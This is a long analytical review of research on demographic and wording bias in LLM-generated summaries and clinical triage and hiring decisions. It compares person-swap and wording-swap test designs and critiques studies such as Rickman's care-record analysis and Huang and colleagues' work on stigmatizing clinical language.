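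A summarizer might favor sentences with judgmental wording because they contain useful information. "Insists his pain is still a 10," for example, includes a pain score, which a summary should keep. To find out whether the wording matters, a researcher would have to replace that sentence with "still has 10/10 pain" in the same note and see whether the model selects it just as often.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared LLM summaries with their source texts. On average, models changed the sentiment of the text in 21.86% of cases, and in 5.94% the summary drew disproportionately on the beginning of the source. Both figures measure departures from the source, so they exclude bias that the model repeated from it. They do not show bias against any group, which would require the changes to be more frequent or more damaging for some people than for others.

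### Two persons and two wordings

A person-swap test changes only the person described in a note, and a wording-swap test changes only the wording. Combining them, with two people and two wordings, gives four versions of the same note, all with the same facts. In this invented example, a model reads a note about a man in pain and scores from 0 to 100 how strongly he should be treated.

| | Neutral wording | Coded wording | Loss from coded wording |
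|---|---|---|---|
| White patient | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Black patient | 76 | 56 | 20 |
| Gap between patients | 4 | 14 | 10 |

The comparison within the neutral column isolates introduced bias. The text has no slant and only the patient's race differs, so the 4-point gap must come from the model.

Comparing scores within a row isolates the effect of wording. The white patient's score drops 10 points when "has" becomes "insists" and "could not get to the pharmacy" becomes "noncompliant". If doctors use such wording more often for Black patients, a model that responds to it will give those patients lower scores on average. The scores inherit bias this way even if the model does not take race into account.

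The bottom right cell is the interaction, the difference between the two losses. The same coded words lower the Black patient's score by 20 points and the white patient's by 10. An interaction like this means that the model treats the words differently depending on whom they describe, so it adds its own bias, mainly when the text is already slanted. A person-swap test on neutral notes would reveal the gap of 4 but not the gap of 14 on coded notes. An interaction can also go the other way. A model trained to guard against racism might discount "noncompliant" when the patient is Black, and the coded wording would then lower his score less than the white patient's.

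Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences. The estimate combines four uncertain averages, and detecting an interaction takes about four times as much data as detecting an average difference of the same size. An apparent interaction can also be an artifact of the scale, because the score of a patient already at 5 out of 100 can fall almost no further. Huang and colleagues varied both demographics and wording in their vignettes, but they compared the sizes of the two effects rather than testing whether one changes the other.

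An interaction also makes it impossible to give a single figure for how much of a real gap is inherited. Suppose doctors at a hospital use the coded wording in 10% of notes about white patients and 30% of notes about Black patients. With the scores in the table, the white patients average 79 and the Black patients 70, a gap of 9 points. If the model scored everyone as it scores white patients, the Black patients' notes would average 77, which makes 2 points of the gap inherited and 7 introduced. If it scored everyone as it scores Black patients, the white patients' notes would average 74, which makes 4 points inherited and 5 introduced. Both calculations are valid, and they would agree if the coded wording lowered white and Black patients' scores by the same amount.

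Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, address this problem for discrimination in general. They distinguish direct discrimination, which is unequal treatment of people with identical files, from systemic discrimination, which is inequality that comes from earlier discrimination already in the files. They show that the split between the two can depend on the order of the calculation, and they offer averaging the results from both orders as one option. In the invented hospital, averaging would give 3 points inherited and 6 introduced.

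They also ran an experiment with letters of reference. A language model wrote letters from résumés that were identical except for a male or female name, and the letters differed in the usual ways, with more about independence for men and more about diligence for women. They then showed 296 hiring managers in science and technology three kinds of application: a man with a letter written for a man, a woman with a letter written for a man (with the name and pronouns changed), and a woman with a letter written for a woman.

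Changing only the name and pronouns made no significant difference to the managers' ratings. Changing the letter lowered the woman's rated chance of advancing by about 27% of a standard deviation and her expected wage by about 43%. A standard person-swap test would have compared only the first two kinds of application and found no significant difference.

The experiment fills only three of the four cells, because no manager saw a man with a letter written for a woman. It cannot show whether such a letter would hurt a man just as much, or whether managers hold "diligent" against women in particular. Because the readers were people, it also does not show how a model would score the same letters. But it adds to the doubts about word counts. When the researchers controlled for how much each letter said about ability, leadership, agency and standing out, the gap between men and women barely shrank.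 Something in the letters that the usual word lists did not capture influenced the managers.

### Should a summary repeat its source's bias?

Choosing between the equal and the corrected scores in the simulation also means choosing what summaries are for. Steen and Markert's definitions assume that a summary should be faithful to its source, and they acknowledge that these definitions are not universal. They accept equal representation as a valid aim, but point out that a model can achieve it only by counteracting the bias in its input, which would probably make the summary less useful.

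In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) explain why people who oppose discrimination can still disagree about how to test for it. They distinguish the truth that matters for a decision, the record of it, and the model's output. In the sickle cell case, these would be the man's actual pain, the trainee's note, and the summary. We usually can't measure the truth directly, so every test relies on an assumption about the record. One assumption is that the record matches the truth, which *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) calls "what you see is what you get". Another is that the groups do not really differ, so any gap between them in the record is an error. Yeom and Tschantz think neither is likely to be true in practice and propose a range of positions in between, depending on how biased the record is.

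They define "disparity amplification" as a gap in the output that is larger than the gap in the truth. This is a stricter test than comparing the output with the source text. Suppose doctors cast doubt on 10% of Black patients and 6% of white patients in their notes, and the summaries reproduce those rates exactly. If the two groups are equally truthful, the real gap is zero, so the 4-point gap in the summaries counts as disparity amplification even though the summaries are faithful to the notes.

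The best argument for faithfulness is that the model has only the note. It cannot examine the patient or ask the trainee what happened, so it cannot determine whether "refused" is an unfair description of a frightened man or an accurate report that the next doctor needs. A model that evened out such words between groups would delete some true statements along with the unfair ones. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of predicting physical strength, where requiring equal results for men and women could make the predictions useless. Correction can also hide evidence of bias. If a summarizer silently rewrites every "insists", a hospital that reviews only the summaries will conclude that its doctors write fairly, even though the original notes remain in the charts.

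The best argument for correcting inherited bias is that people act on summaries, and copying the source accurately does not excuse the result. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that European Union anti-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, or equality in practice. They recommend "bias transforming" fairness measures, which do not accept existing inequality as the baseline. They are writing about machine learning in general, and models that score applicants or patients are much closer than summaries to the decisions that such law usually covers.

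Even a careful reader may not fully correct for a biased note, which weakens one possible defence of faithful summaries. Bohren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which nurses record the family history of white patients in more serious language than the same history in Black patients. The doctor suspects this and compensates by recommending cancer screening slightly more often for Black patients than for white patients with identical files. An economist who compares patients with identical files finds discrimination against white patients, while one who compares patients who told the nurse the same things finds discrimination against Black patients, because the doctor did not compensate enough. A model that tried to compensate for biased notes would likewise appear biased in a person-swap test. Someone who reads only a summary, without knowing who wrote the note, is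 less able to correct for its bias than this doctor.

A faithful summary does harm when it repeats wording that adds a judgment but no information. A doctor loses no information if "insists his pain is still a 10" becomes "still has 10/10 pain". The harm grows as the phrase spreads. If three faithful summaries in a row repeat one trainee's guess about drug-seeking, the next doctor may think three colleagues shared that suspicion. Sethi and colleagues argue that hospitals need active measures to stop such language from spreading.

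A summary of clinical notes can often be both accurate and free of stigmatizing language. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a checklist that physicians use to judge AI summaries on both standards. The raters also judged the original notes for stigmatizing language, which allows a rough comparison. Finding it in both the notes and the summary suggests that the model carried it over, while finding it only in the summary suggests that the model introduced it. But a yes-or-no judgment cannot detect amplification, because the invented 40-sentence note and its five-sentence summary would both get a "yes" for stigmatizing language.

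The raters also often disagreed about what needed correcting. After training, they were unanimous about whether the notes contained stigmatizing language only 61% of the time. They were unanimous about the summaries 87% of the time, but agreement may have been easier there because few summaries contained any. A model instructed to remove stigmatizing language would have to classify cases on which trained physicians disagreed.

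When a suspicion might matter, a good compromise is for the summary to keep it and say whose it was, as in "A trainee who had known him for an hour thought drug-seeking was possible." This is more faithful and less damaging than "drug-seeking behavior noted", though it takes up more of a short summary. Letters of reference are harder because the judgment is often the whole content. If a summarizer turns "with some support she could do well" into "she could do well", it removes a reservation the employer may have been entitled to know about, and nothing in the letter shows whether the reservation was fair. When many people wrote the source, as with customer reviews, a faithful summary also has to give each opinion its due share. A score cannot show any of this, including that a doubt came from a trainee, so whoever designs the scoring has to decide in advance whether that doubt should count.

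## Experiments that change the person and keep the text

A person-swap test compares two summaries of the same source, so it does not require deciding what a summary should keep from that source. However, *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, which used matched pairs of psychiatric cases, notes that such pairs show that the demographic change caused the difference, but not why the model responded to it.

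Early results on summaries were fairly reassuring. Steen and Markert tested seven models on news articles: two versions each of the older summarizers BART and Pegasus, and three sizes of Llama 2. The models' inclusion scores for gender ranged from 0.00 to 0.04, but 81% to 94% of the people they hallucinated were men. Many of the hallucinated people were public figures from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, and others were CNN or BBC contributors whom BART and Pegasus wrongly credited with writing the article. One version of BART also wrote "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, often when a woman took up a powerful post, but "first man" only once.

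Steen and Markert warned that news may be an easy case, because a model can do well by copying the top of the article. Social workers' notes don't follow a convention of putting the main points first, so summarizing them requires more choices about what to include.

### Care records for Mr. and Mrs. Smith

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real records from a London local authority. Social workers there write a short "pen portrait" of each older person's needs. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and dropped those that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as any that mentioned a mastectomy. Llama 3 then corrected the spelling and wrote an opposite-gender version of each portrait. A program discarded pairs whose sentences did not match in number and length, leaving records of 617 people, 361 of them women.

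Four models summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were from 2024. BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks.

Rickman first compared the summaries' sentiment, using classifiers that score how positive a sentence is. One of three candidate classifiers gave different scores to the male and female versions of the source texts, so Rickman dropped it. The other two, SiEBERT and Regard, both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men, by 0.042 and 0.007 on scales from 0 to 1. The gaps are small, and the two classifiers' scores were barely correlated (0.09). A more positive summary of a care record is also not necessarily better for the person it describes, since leaving out an illness can make it more positive.

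Word counts gave clearer results. Rickman listed terms for four themes and counted them in the summaries. Both versions of each record contained these terms equally often, so a summarizer unaffected by gender should have used them about equally for men and women.

| Terms counted | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
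| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. Llama 3's term counts for men and women differed by no more than about 1% on every theme.

Rickman also compared individual words. A word counted as different only if it passed two tests, one on its total count and one comparing the two versions of the same record. No words passed for Llama 3, but 2 did for T5, 21 for BART and 34 for Gemma. Gemma used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. It used "despite" 753 times for women and 478 for men, often in sentences about how well a woman was coping.

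The largest difference was in the word "text", which Gemma used 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Its summaries of women often opened with "The text describes", while its summaries of men began with the person. Several of the other 33 words, including "describe", "highlight" and "mention", come from the same phrasing, so they are not separate findings. Some of the counts are hard to interpret. For example, "able" was also more common for men, which does not fit neatly with the idea that the summaries made men's needs sound more severe.

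Pairs of sentences show more directly what a reader could lose. These all come from Gemma:

| Summary of the man | Summary of the woman |
|---|---|
| "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
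| "unable to receive chemotherapy" | chemotherapy "not recommended" |

Gemma could have produced such pairs by inventing illnesses for men or by leaving out women's illnesses. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across the four models, in which a term was absent from the source record. Gemma therefore introduced bias mainly by leaving information out of summaries about women, and a check for false statements would not have caught it.

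The older models also sometimes selected different facts for the man and the woman. BART's summary for one woman ended with the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which was missing from the man's version. From another record, T5 generated "He is fine" for the man and "She was dishevelled" for the woman.

A single pair is weak evidence, because these models generate text partly at random and can summarize the same text differently on two runs. Rickman also picked the pairs as illustrations. But random variation would not consistently shift the totals in one direction, and Gemma showed a similar pattern on about 400 synthetic records.

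### What testing thousands of words does

Rickman tested thousands of words. At the usual 5% threshold, a test of 2,000 words would flag about 100 of them even if the model ignored gender. To limit these false alarms, Rickman used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the words from the smallest p-value to the largest and sets a limit for each rank. With 2,000 words, the limit would be 0.000025 for the first word and 0.00025 for the tenth. The method flags every word down to the last one that meets its limit, so that on average no more than about 5% of the flagged words are false alarms.

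The drawback is that real differences in rare words can go undetected. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. As Rickman points out, one sentence about a woman's unwise decisions could still influence the person arranging her care.

Llama 3's theme totals were almost equal, so the null result does not seem to be a missed large effect. But word counts can miss differences in order, emphasis or tone. Rickman also mentions a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia content, so the result may not extend to other kinds of text. Llama 3 also prepared the records it then summarized. I see no obvious reason why this would hide a gender gap, but using a separate model would have made the test cleaner.

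Rickman argues that summaries like Gemma's could lead to women receiving less care, because councils allocate services by need. That is plausible, but no social worker in the study made a decision from the summaries. The Guardian's headline, *AI tools used by English councils downplay women's health issues, study finds* (2025), went further than the evidence. Rickman said in the article that nobody knew which models the councils were using. Google replied that the study had tested the first generation of Gemma, which was by then in its third, and that the company had never recommended the model for medical use.

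### Résumés, and decisions made from summaries

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, studied six models that wrote résumé summaries and four that ranked résumés against job postings. The researchers gave each résumé first names common among Black women, white women, Black men or white men, and kept the surname Williams throughout. In some versions they also changed the extracurricular activities, for example from Girls Who Code to Black Girls Code, so those versions differed in more than the name.

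The team scored each summary on five measures: reading ease, reading time, sentiment, subjectivity, and how favorably it presented the person. They then tested whether the average score differed between groups, separately for each model, length and other setting. Scores differed "meaningfully" between racial groups in up to 20% of these tests, and between men and women in 3%. Each model had 80 tests for race and 80 for gender, so 20% is about 16 race tests.

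With hundreds of résumés in a test, a very small average difference can be statistically significant. The percentage does not show which group fared better. Seshadri and colleagues overstate their result when they write that, in the worst case, 20% of the remaining candidates could be described in less preferable ways. Results also varied by model. Mixtral 8x7B averaged nearly 17% for race, while Command-R showed no racial differences.

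To check whether the five measures matter to recruiters, the team asked six hiring professionals to choose between pairs of summaries that differed in content, such as whether they included numbers. Most had preferences, though not always the same ones, and the measures detected the differences the recruiters cared about. The test did not show that the gaps between racial groups were large enough to change anyone's choice.

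Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, came closer to testing whether a difference in summaries would affect a decision. Working with the Dutch employment agency UWV, they took 70 short requests, such as loan and visa applications, each with arguments for and against. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background in both English and Dutch versions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarized each request, and a script masked the demographic words. The model then read the masked summary and answered yes or no. If the summary had made some applicants sound more deserving, the probability of a yes should have differed between groups.

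Only one of the 64 estimated demographic effects was significant, a higher chance of a yes for 25-year-olds with GPT-3.5 in English. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three. But when the same models decided directly from the original requests, they clearly favored women, younger people and African Americans. For example, on Dutch requests that stated the applicant's background and where GPT-4o's answer was not already near-certain, it was 19 percentage points more likely to say yes to African Americans than to European Americans.

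This suggests that a model can discriminate when it makes a decision and still write an even-handed summary of the same text. But the requests averaged only 120 words, which left little to omit. The answers to many were also so one-sided that a mild slant in the summary might not have changed them. A real official would also see the applicant's name next to the summary.

### A team of models and one word of race

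Some newer medical systems have several copies of a model discuss a case before answering, on the theory that they will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, examined what happens to bias in such teams. They took 120 cases from a database of real emergency department visits and changed one word in each, for example from "a 47-year-old White male" to "a 47-year-old Black male".

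This experiment tests triage decisions rather than summaries. The models read a few lines assembled from structured database fields and filled in a six-item form, which included whether to order tests and how strong a painkiller to give. The main outcome was the triage level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

Each team had five copies of the same model. The copies answered independently, read some of the others' answers and revised their own over two rounds, and a final step combined the results. Wang and colleagues compared four designs:

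- In the shared pool, every copy read the answers of the other four.
- In the ring, each copy read its two neighbors.
- In the chain, each copy read only the one before it.
- In the hub design, one copy read the other four, which read only the hub.

The five models and four designs made 20 kinds of team, and all 20 gave Black patients more urgent triage on average. The gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a level, and the largest is equivalent to about seven in every hundred Black patients moving up one level. Discussion increased the gap in 12 of the 20 teams, left it unchanged in one and reduced it in seven, but never removed it. No design was consistently best or worst.

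One case shows how agreement can hide a difference by race. A man had developed a fever two days after a medical procedure and had once had a sudden cardiac arrest. When the record listed him as white, all five copies chose level 3. When it listed him as Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3. Those two, the only ones that matched the answers for the white patient, switched to level 2 after reading the others' answers. Both versions ended in unanimous decisions, one level apart.

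Checking only one version of each patient misses this gap, because either level is defensible for such a man. Average accuracy doesn't reveal it either, since it was nearly the same for Black and white versions. When two of the models were rerun and had to give reasons, they assigned different triage levels to the Black and white versions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations for these levels mentioned race.

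A person-swap test on one copy of a model finds the racial gap. All five models showed it before any discussion, and Llama rated the Black version more urgent in 99 of the 110 cases where the swap changed its triage level. But the gap in one copy can differ in size from the team's gap. In the ring design, for instance, Qwen3's gap grew from 0.036 in the independent answers to 0.058 in the final decision.

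Wang and colleagues report only one disparity that tests of single models missed entirely. During discussion in the hub design, copies of Qwen3 began to recommend more imaging for men than for women. The pattern appeared in all ten cases where the imaging gap changed in the first round, but it had disappeared by the final decision. The result was exploratory, came from one model, and would not have changed anyone's treatment.

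The more important finding for scores is that bias can survive in numbers alone. When the researchers removed the word naming the patient's race from the case text used in the final step, the gap changed by no more than about 0.02 in any team. The five answers combined in that step already reflected the patient's race.

### Why the results differ

Gemma and Llama 3 produced different results on the same records and tests, so at least some of the variation comes from the models. The studies do not show whether training data, later fine-tuning or something else is responsible. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found even larger differences on clinical questions. Adding a demographic phrase changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers overall, but some versions of the phrase changed more than 60% of OpenBioLLM's answers.

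Such percentages can be misleading, because a model may change its answer after almost any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. They then reanalyzed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style. When they compared each effect with that of a paraphrase, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

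Seshadri and colleagues saw the same problem in the models that ranked résumés. Replacing a name with another from the same group moved candidates out of the top results about as often as replacing it with one from a different group. They did not run this comparison for the summaries. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, includes a same-group name swap as a control, replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", in addition to changing the patient's gender.

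This objection is much weaker when the changes go mostly one way. If a model is just unstable, swapping the person should help and harm each group about equally. Gemma's word counts and the triage decisions in *Disparity Laundering* each shifted consistently in one direction. Yang and colleagues' method also detects this kind of bias, and did so when a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

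The amount of bias also depends on the task. Huijzer and Chen found strong bias in decisions but almost none in summaries, even with the same models and requests. A model has more room to favor someone when it decides yes or no than when it summarizes a short text whose main points are hard to leave out.

### The bias that both versions share

Person-swap tests keep the wording the same, so they miss bias inherited from the wording. For example, a note might say that a man with a fever "denies chills," whether it describes him as Black or white. The test would show no difference even if doctors wrote "denies" more often about Black patients and the model took symptoms less seriously because of that word.

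In real use, inherited and introduced bias may point in opposite directions. Doctors' notes express more doubt about Black patients, while the models in two of these studies favored Black people when everything else was equal. A hospital that compared average scores might find no gap because the two biases had partly canceled out. This canceling would not help a patient whose record contained an unusually harsh note.

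Rickman's results have the same limit. Suppose the London social workers described women's needs more mildly than men's. The comparison uses each record twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, so it would not measure this difference. Llama 3 could pass the test perfectly and still repeat all of the social workers' bias in its summaries.

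## Experiments that change the wording and keep the person

A wording-swap test can detect inherited bias that a person-swap test misses, as long as only the wording differs. But it is hard to change the tone of a note without also changing the facts.

### Four patients, each described two ways

The most thorough test of this kind is *Artificial Intolerance*, in which Huang and colleagues gave nine models notes about four patients. One had a sickle cell pain crisis, one had obesity and a painful knee, one had cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and swollen legs, and one had widespread pain that might be fibromyalgia, a condition that no laboratory test can confirm. For each patient they prepared 21 stigmatizing phrases, seven of each kind:

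- Doubt is wording that casts suspicion on what the patient reports, such as "claims" or "supposedly".
- Blame is wording that puts missed treatment down to the patient's failings, such as "noncompliant" or "no-showed".
- Maligning is wording that demeans the patient, such as "narcotic dependent".

The researchers used these phrases to write 15 versions of each note. One was neutral, nine had 1, 4 or 7 phrases of a single kind, and five had a random mix of 1, 4, 7, 14 or all 21. They then repeated every version with 128 combinations of name, age, gender and race. For the sickle cell patient, who was always Black, they varied sexual orientation instead of race. Each model therefore received 1,920 notes per illness. The models, which dated from 2025 and early 2026, included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and several Chinese systems.

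The model took the clinician's role and chose one of four treatments. The least responsive option scored 0 points, two intermediate options scored 50 each, and the most comprehensive scored 100. For the painful knee, continuing the current plan scored 0, an MRI or a referral to a surgeon scored 50, and both together scored 100. For the sickle cell patient, the 0-point option was ketorolac and the 100-point option was a 4 mg dose of hydromorphone. The effect of the wording was the score on the stigmatizing note minus the score on the neutral one.

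A higher score means more treatment, which is not always better treatment. If a man's knee has hurt for three months, a cautious doctor might continue physical therapy rather than order an MRI and refer him to a surgeon. A drop in the score shows that the model treated the same patient differently, but not which answer was correct. An average drop of 10 points could mean either that a fifth of the answers moved down one step or that a tenth fell from the top option to the bottom.

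The models also filled in a ten-item questionnaire from 2009 that measures how clinicians feel about patients in a sickle cell crisis. Its items cover how much the clinician likes and respects the patient, and how likely the clinician thinks the patient is to exaggerate discomfort, ignore medical advice, abuse drugs or manipulate staff. Higher totals mean a more favorable attitude.

### One sentence was enough

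All nine models chose less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence lowered the scores significantly, and they kept falling as Huang and colleagues increased the number of these sentences from one to seven. Sentences expressing doubt lowered the treatment scores most, and those expressing blame the attitude scores.

Treatment scores fell furthest for the fibromyalgia patient, followed by the patients with obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia gives a model little objective evidence to weigh against the doctor's doubts. That is plausible, but with only one patient per illness, the ranking could just as well come from how each note was written or which treatments were offered.

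Qwen and DeepSeek reduced treatment most, and GLM reduced it least. On the attitude questionnaire, Gemini's scores fell most and Claude's fell least. A model's rank on one measure was therefore a poor guide to its rank on the other, so a hospital could not choose a safe model from its questionnaire answers about respect for the patient.

The statistical tests make the results look more general than they are. The 128 versions of a note share almost every word, so they are closer to repeated readings of one note than to separate notes. They reliably show how a model responds to that note, but the whole experiment uses only four underlying notes. A stronger design would use fewer demographic combinations and many more patients.

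The experiment also lacked a neutral paraphrase as a control, so some of the changes may be the ordinary instability that Yang and colleagues measured. But instability does not explain why the changes went in the same direction for every model, or why more phrases had a larger effect. The objection is strongest for the single-sentence result, where the change is smallest.

### Did only the tone change?

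Huang and colleagues attribute the whole effect to the wording because vital signs and laboratory results were identical in both versions. But a note contains other facts, and some of those changed:

| Neutral note | Stigmatizing note | What changes besides the tone |
|---|---|---|
| "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | Nothing |
| "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | How often he takes extra, and whether he runs out |
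| "Range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" | "Poor effort with range of motion testing" | The reason for the poor result |
| "eager to try pregabalin" so that he can exercise | "refuses to try an exercise program" without medication | Whether he is willing to exercise |

In the sickle cell case, the stigmatizing note also reports that the man has been swearing at a nurse, and the neutral note does not. A doctor might fairly prescribe differently for someone who often runs out of oxycodone early. If a model does the same, it may be responding to the information rather than the stigmatizing wording.

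The neutral notes are not perfectly neutral. The one about fibromyalgia calls the patient "understandably frustrated", which invites sympathy. The experiment therefore compares the effects of a kind description and a hostile one, and the effect of a plain description might fall in between.

Doubt is hard to separate from fact for a different reason. The neutral cirrhosis note states that the patient has not drunk alcohol for 18 months, while the other version states that he "claims" this. The patient told the doctor the same thing in both versions, but the doctor vouches for it only in the neutral one. Doctors consider abstinence when deciding on a liver transplant, which was one of the options, so a reader who trusts the doctor has reason to treat "claims" as a warning. But doctors also write "claims" out of habit rather than suspicion, and a model cannot distinguish the two.

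These problems weaken the study less than they might. Phrases of doubt reduced treatment the most, and they mostly don't change the facts, apart from a few like "poor effort". If changed facts were driving the results, we would expect blame to have the largest effect, since "sometimes" became "frequently" there. Researchers could check this by having clinicians list the facts in both versions without seeing them side by side, then rerunning the experiment with only the pairs whose lists match.

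The notes are also synthetic. Real records are longer and messier, and few contain 21 stigmatizing phrases about one person in half a page, so the versions with one phrase are more informative about everyday practice. The phrases themselves are realistic, since Huang and colleagues based them on published classifications of language in real charts.

The attitude scores fell in every model and every illness, even where treatment barely changed. Huang and colleagues conclude that the wording degrades the model's "underlying computational representation of the patient", but the scores cannot show that, because the questionnaire answers are just more text from the model. Finding out how it represents a patient internally would mean examining its internal activity. Some of the items also come close to testing reading comprehension. If a note reports that a man missed his appointment and refused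 a transfusion, a model that rates him as likely to ignore medical advice has understood the note. This may be why blame had the largest effect on these scores, and why they fell most for the sickle cell patient, whose note describes the drug use and conflict that the questionnaire covers.

### Wording against demographics

Huang and colleagues also compared the influence of the wording with that of the patient's name, age, gender, race and sexual orientation. For treatment choices, they used Cramér's V, which is 0 if the choice does not depend on a factor and 1 if the factor fully determines it. For attitudes, they used the share of the variation in scores that each factor explains. On both measures, the wording had a far larger effect than any demographic detail. They infer that the main source of unequal care from AI is shifting from open demographic prejudice to bias hidden in the wording.

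The comparison is uneven because it compares as many as 21 hostile phrases with a single name or word indicating race. It also measures the effect of the wording once it is in a note, but the gap between groups depends just as much on how often doctors write that way about each group.

Suppose stigmatizing language lowers a patient's score by 20 points. Himmelstein and colleagues found their listed terms in 0.67 percentage points more of the notes about Black patients than of those about white patients. Multiplying the two gives an average gap of about 0.13 points. Under the broader definition of doubt, the racial difference was roughly four percentage points, which gives a gap of about 0.8 points. A model that scored every Black patient 1 point lower would produce a larger average gap than either, though nobody would notice 1 point in a single case.

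The finding shows that wording does great harm to the few patients with a hostile note, whatever their race, and none to most patients. An audit that compares group averages would largely miss those few. The finding does not establish that wording causes most of the racial inequality in a model's decisions.

### Triage with a known outcome

These treatment choices could not be checked against patient outcomes because the patients were fictional. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas used real patients in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff assigned the wrong triage level to about a third of the most urgent cases.

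UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study that used emergency records from two academic hospitals, Stanford in California and Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts. Each comparison matched two patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. Three open-source models had to pick the patient more likely to deteriorate, and their accuracy was well above chance. The researchers then added a detail to the record of the patient who did deteriorate and checked whether the model switched to the other patient.

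*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model away from the right patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and it did some harm with every model and at both hospitals. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies turned the model away from the right patient in up to 9.5%. Both percentages are the worst results, and the models varied widely. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

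Most of this is a test of information. A record that mentions 17 visits tells the model something that a record without them does not. The team also compared "neutral" with "stigmatizing" phrasing, and the stigmatizing version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the two examples that UT Southwestern gives are not the same facts in different words:

- "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" against "17 visits in the past 12 months"
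- "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" against "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today"

A patient in treatment for addiction is in a different medical situation from one who injected heroin this morning. "17 visits in the past 12 months" is a count with no judgmental wording, while "multiple chronic conditions" suggests a sicker patient. If the other pairs resemble these two, the figure of 1.4 to 7.1 points combines the effects of wording and facts, which can't be separated using the figure alone. A test that changed only the wording would compare "used heroin intravenously today" with "heroin abuser, last use today".

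The study has the advantage of being able to identify some changes as mistakes, because the patients whom the model moved down the line really did get worse. But the researchers inserted the detail about frequent visits, so the outcome could not depend on it. Among real patients who seem equally ill on arrival, frequent visitors may deteriorate less often than others. Giving them lower priority would then be right on average, even though it was wrong for the patients in this test. Finding out would require records in which the visits actually happened.

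### When wording and group interact

Coded wording may also disadvantage one group more than another, as the earlier table of invented pain scores illustrated. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, looked for this interaction in recruitment. They varied the language of job postings, not assessments, so their results apply to letters and reviews only by analogy.

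The researchers wrote 20 job postings in agentic language ("competitive", "decisive") and 20 in communal language ("collaborative", "supportive"). Six small open-weight models then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The only information the models received about the candidate was his or her gender and the fact that he or she was looking for work.

| Candidate | Agentic postings | Communal postings | Difference |
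|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |
| Woman minus man | −0.13 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Agentic language lowered the scores significantly for women but not for men. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this a penalty for women, but women scored almost the same as men on agentic postings and clearly higher on communal ones. This suggests that most of the interaction comes from models favoring women for communal jobs, which is also a stereotype but would need a different remedy.

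The evidence for the interaction is also weaker than it seems. A significant result for women and a nonsignificant one for men do not show that the two differ, and the researchers did not test the 0.56 directly. The jobs also differed, with titles like "Regional Director" in the agentic postings and "Patient Care Coordinator" in the communal ones. The differences were 0.69 for women and 0.28 for men when the models saw only the descriptions, so the titles did not cause the result, but descriptions of a sales job and a caring job still differ in more than style.

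The race experiment controlled for the job better, because both postings in each pair had the same title. One used inclusive language and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be code for excluding people. The coded version lowered scores by 2.20 points for Black candidates and 1.00 for white candidates, but the two groups ended up with almost the same score, 6.25 and 6.16. Black candidates lost more because they had started higher, at 8.45 against 7.16, on the inclusive postings, which explicitly welcomed underrepresented applicants. Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that such bare profiles probably exaggerate the effects, since the model has little besides a person's race or gender to base a score on.

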